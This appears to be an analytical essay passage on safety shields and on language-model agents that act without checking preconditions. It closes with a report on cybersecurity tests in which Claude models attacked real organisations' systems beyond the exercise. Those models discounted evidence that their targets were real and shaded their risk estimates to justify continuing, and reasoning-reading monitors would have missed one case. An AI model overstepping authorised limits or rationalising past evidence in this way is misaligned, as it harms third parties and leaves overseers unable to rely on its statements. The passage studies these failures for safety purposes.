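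Suppose the floor of the nine-cell grid is slippery, so the robot sometimes slides two cells instead of moving one, but the shield's model leaves this out. The robot goes left, and the shield correctly concludes that it is in a1. The shield then allows the robot to go right, and the robot slides past b1 into the trap. The shield followed its procedure perfectly, but its knowledge that the move was safe depended on a model with no slipping.

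If the model includes slipping, the shield blocks the move to the right from a1. The robot can still go up twice and then right to the exit.

Carr and colleagues prove that, for a shield that only has to avoid forbidden states, the model must include every move that happens in reality, though it may also include moves that never do. The extra moves only make the shield more cautious, because adding runs can remove this kind of knowledge but not create it. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) likewise doesn't guarantee safety in environments that don't conform to the shield's assumptions.

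Two studies from 2026 try to reduce this dependence by learning the model from data, in environments where the agent can see the current state:

- Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that a shield built on single estimates of the probabilities can let an agent violate its safety requirement. Their own shield uses a range for each probability and guards against the worst case. With high confidence, the ranges contain the true values and the guarantee holds.
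- *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that updates its model as the agent explores. In most test environments, agents committed about as many violations as they did with a shield that had the true model.

These methods can correct wrong probabilities, but someone still has to choose the list of states. Scarbro and Mangal's harshest test has a similar limit. They chose the error rates within their estimated ranges that would cause the most failures, so the test doesn't show what happens when the true rates lie outside those ranges.

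### Language-model agents that don't look first

Nobody can list every state of a company's computers or of the internet, so an agent built on a language model usually has to decide for itself what to check. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such agents check before acting. Its 50 tasks included moving patients between hospital beds and assigning traffic to servers. Each action had preconditions, and an agent failed the task immediately if it attempted an action whose precondition was false. Agents could look up the current state at any time, and had enough turns to do so before every step of the shortest solution.

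The agents looked up the state before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the episodes in which they acted, they never looked it up. About two thirds of the episodes with solvable tasks ended because the agent attempted an action whose precondition was false. The best agent solved 40% of these tasks, although the same model solved 77.5% when it had to write a complete plan in advance.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, none of which reasons at length before answering. They chose these models because the prompting methods under study were designed for such models. The rates are therefore weak evidence about current agents, and the newest models in Zhao and colleagues' reservation tests were more careful.

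Some of the failures happened because the agent didn't work out what its information implied. Nothing in these tasks happened by chance, so an agent that had read the starting situation and the rules could work out the state after each action. In the technical sense, it knew whether each precondition held without looking again, but looking up the state would have made the answer easier to see.

Asking the same model to review each action before it took effect hardly helped. False preconditions ended 66% of episodes with the reviewer and 67% without it. The reviewer had the same history as the agent and couldn't look up the state. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest having a separate program check each action against the actual state and block any whose precondition is false.

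In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that checks commands before a computer runs them. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also flagged 10% of valid ones. Because it misses some invalid commands, passing the check doesn't establish that a command is valid. Validity may also be the wrong condition to test, since a valid command can delete the only copy of a database.

### A briefing that could not establish the condition

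In 2026, Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their cybersecurity skills. The models' task was to find a piece of secret information hidden in a fictional company's computers. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported three such incidents. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth and analysed the first three in detail.

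Suppose a model in these tests may attack a system only if that system is part of the exercise. The briefing says the model has no internet access, which would mean it can reach only systems in the exercise. But the briefing would be the same if someone had misconfigured the network and the target were real. If that could have happened, a model with only the briefing to go on doesn't know that its target is simulated.

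By the theorem, a model that never broke the rule would have had to refuse to attack if it had only the briefing to rely on, even in correctly isolated tests. To avoid this, the testers had to make the briefing reliable by isolating the network, or give the model another way to tell which systems it could attack. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and notes that none of the instructions listed the systems in the exercise.

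The behaviour of one of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, shows why such a list has to be precise. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared the fictional target's name. It almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

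### Evidence that the models discounted

The models soon had evidence beyond the briefing. Anthropic took each result that Claude Mythos 5 had received from its tools during the incident and showed it, without any context, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of these results probably came from real systems. During the incident itself, Mythos 5 rarely identified new evidence clearly as a sign of the real internet, doing so after only about 1% of its actions.

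The briefing may explain part of this gap, since the copies hadn't read it and had less reason to expect a simulation. But the briefing can't explain how the model's answers changed during the run. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to a harmful plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. Later in the run, when more evidence was available, the figure fell to nearly zero before partly recovering.

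Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to this plan, adding evidence that the system was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at the real thing "or a very complete simulation" and was going ahead regardless.

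Only an explicit message that the machine was live on the public internet always stopped the model from carrying out its plan by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

Mythos 5 behaved roughly as if its rule were "stop only if you know that the target is real", when it should have been "attack only if you know that the target is simulated". If the evidence doesn't settle whether the target is real, the first rule allows the attack and the second forbids it. When Anthropic asked for the probability that a target was real, Mythos 5 answered 5%, which was reason enough to stop under the correct rule. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less.

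An internal research model tested whether its internet connection was real and concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. An agent that takes this possibility seriously can explain away any observation, as in the brain-in-a-vat argument. It may never stop an attack if it stops only when it knows that the target is real, whereas the same doubt prevents it from attacking if it must first know that the target is simulated.

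This model eventually recognised a real company and stopped. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model's original target had gone offline, with the instructions changed to let it end a broken task without penalty. In those replays, it always gave up the task within four turns.

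Models didn't always use the right information when it was in their context. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the last thing it had read was a reminder that only systems named in the task were allowed. It stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. The reminder was part of the model's local state in both cases, so what it knew in the technical sense had not changed.

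In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that it should not have relied on those statements. Tools that examine a model's internal activity gave weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive. The charge of recklessness doesn't depend on this evidence, because a model that sincerely believed it was in a simulation still didn't know that it was.

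Anthropic has since tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. It was simulated, so the test can't show whether they would have said the same on a real network.

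Anthropic also checked whether its new monitors would have caught the original incidents. Those that block harmful actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Others, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Like the reviewer that saw only the agent's own history, they had no independent information about the condition. A program could check the network directly by trying to reach the internet from every machine in the exercise before each test, and cancel the test if any attempt succeeded.
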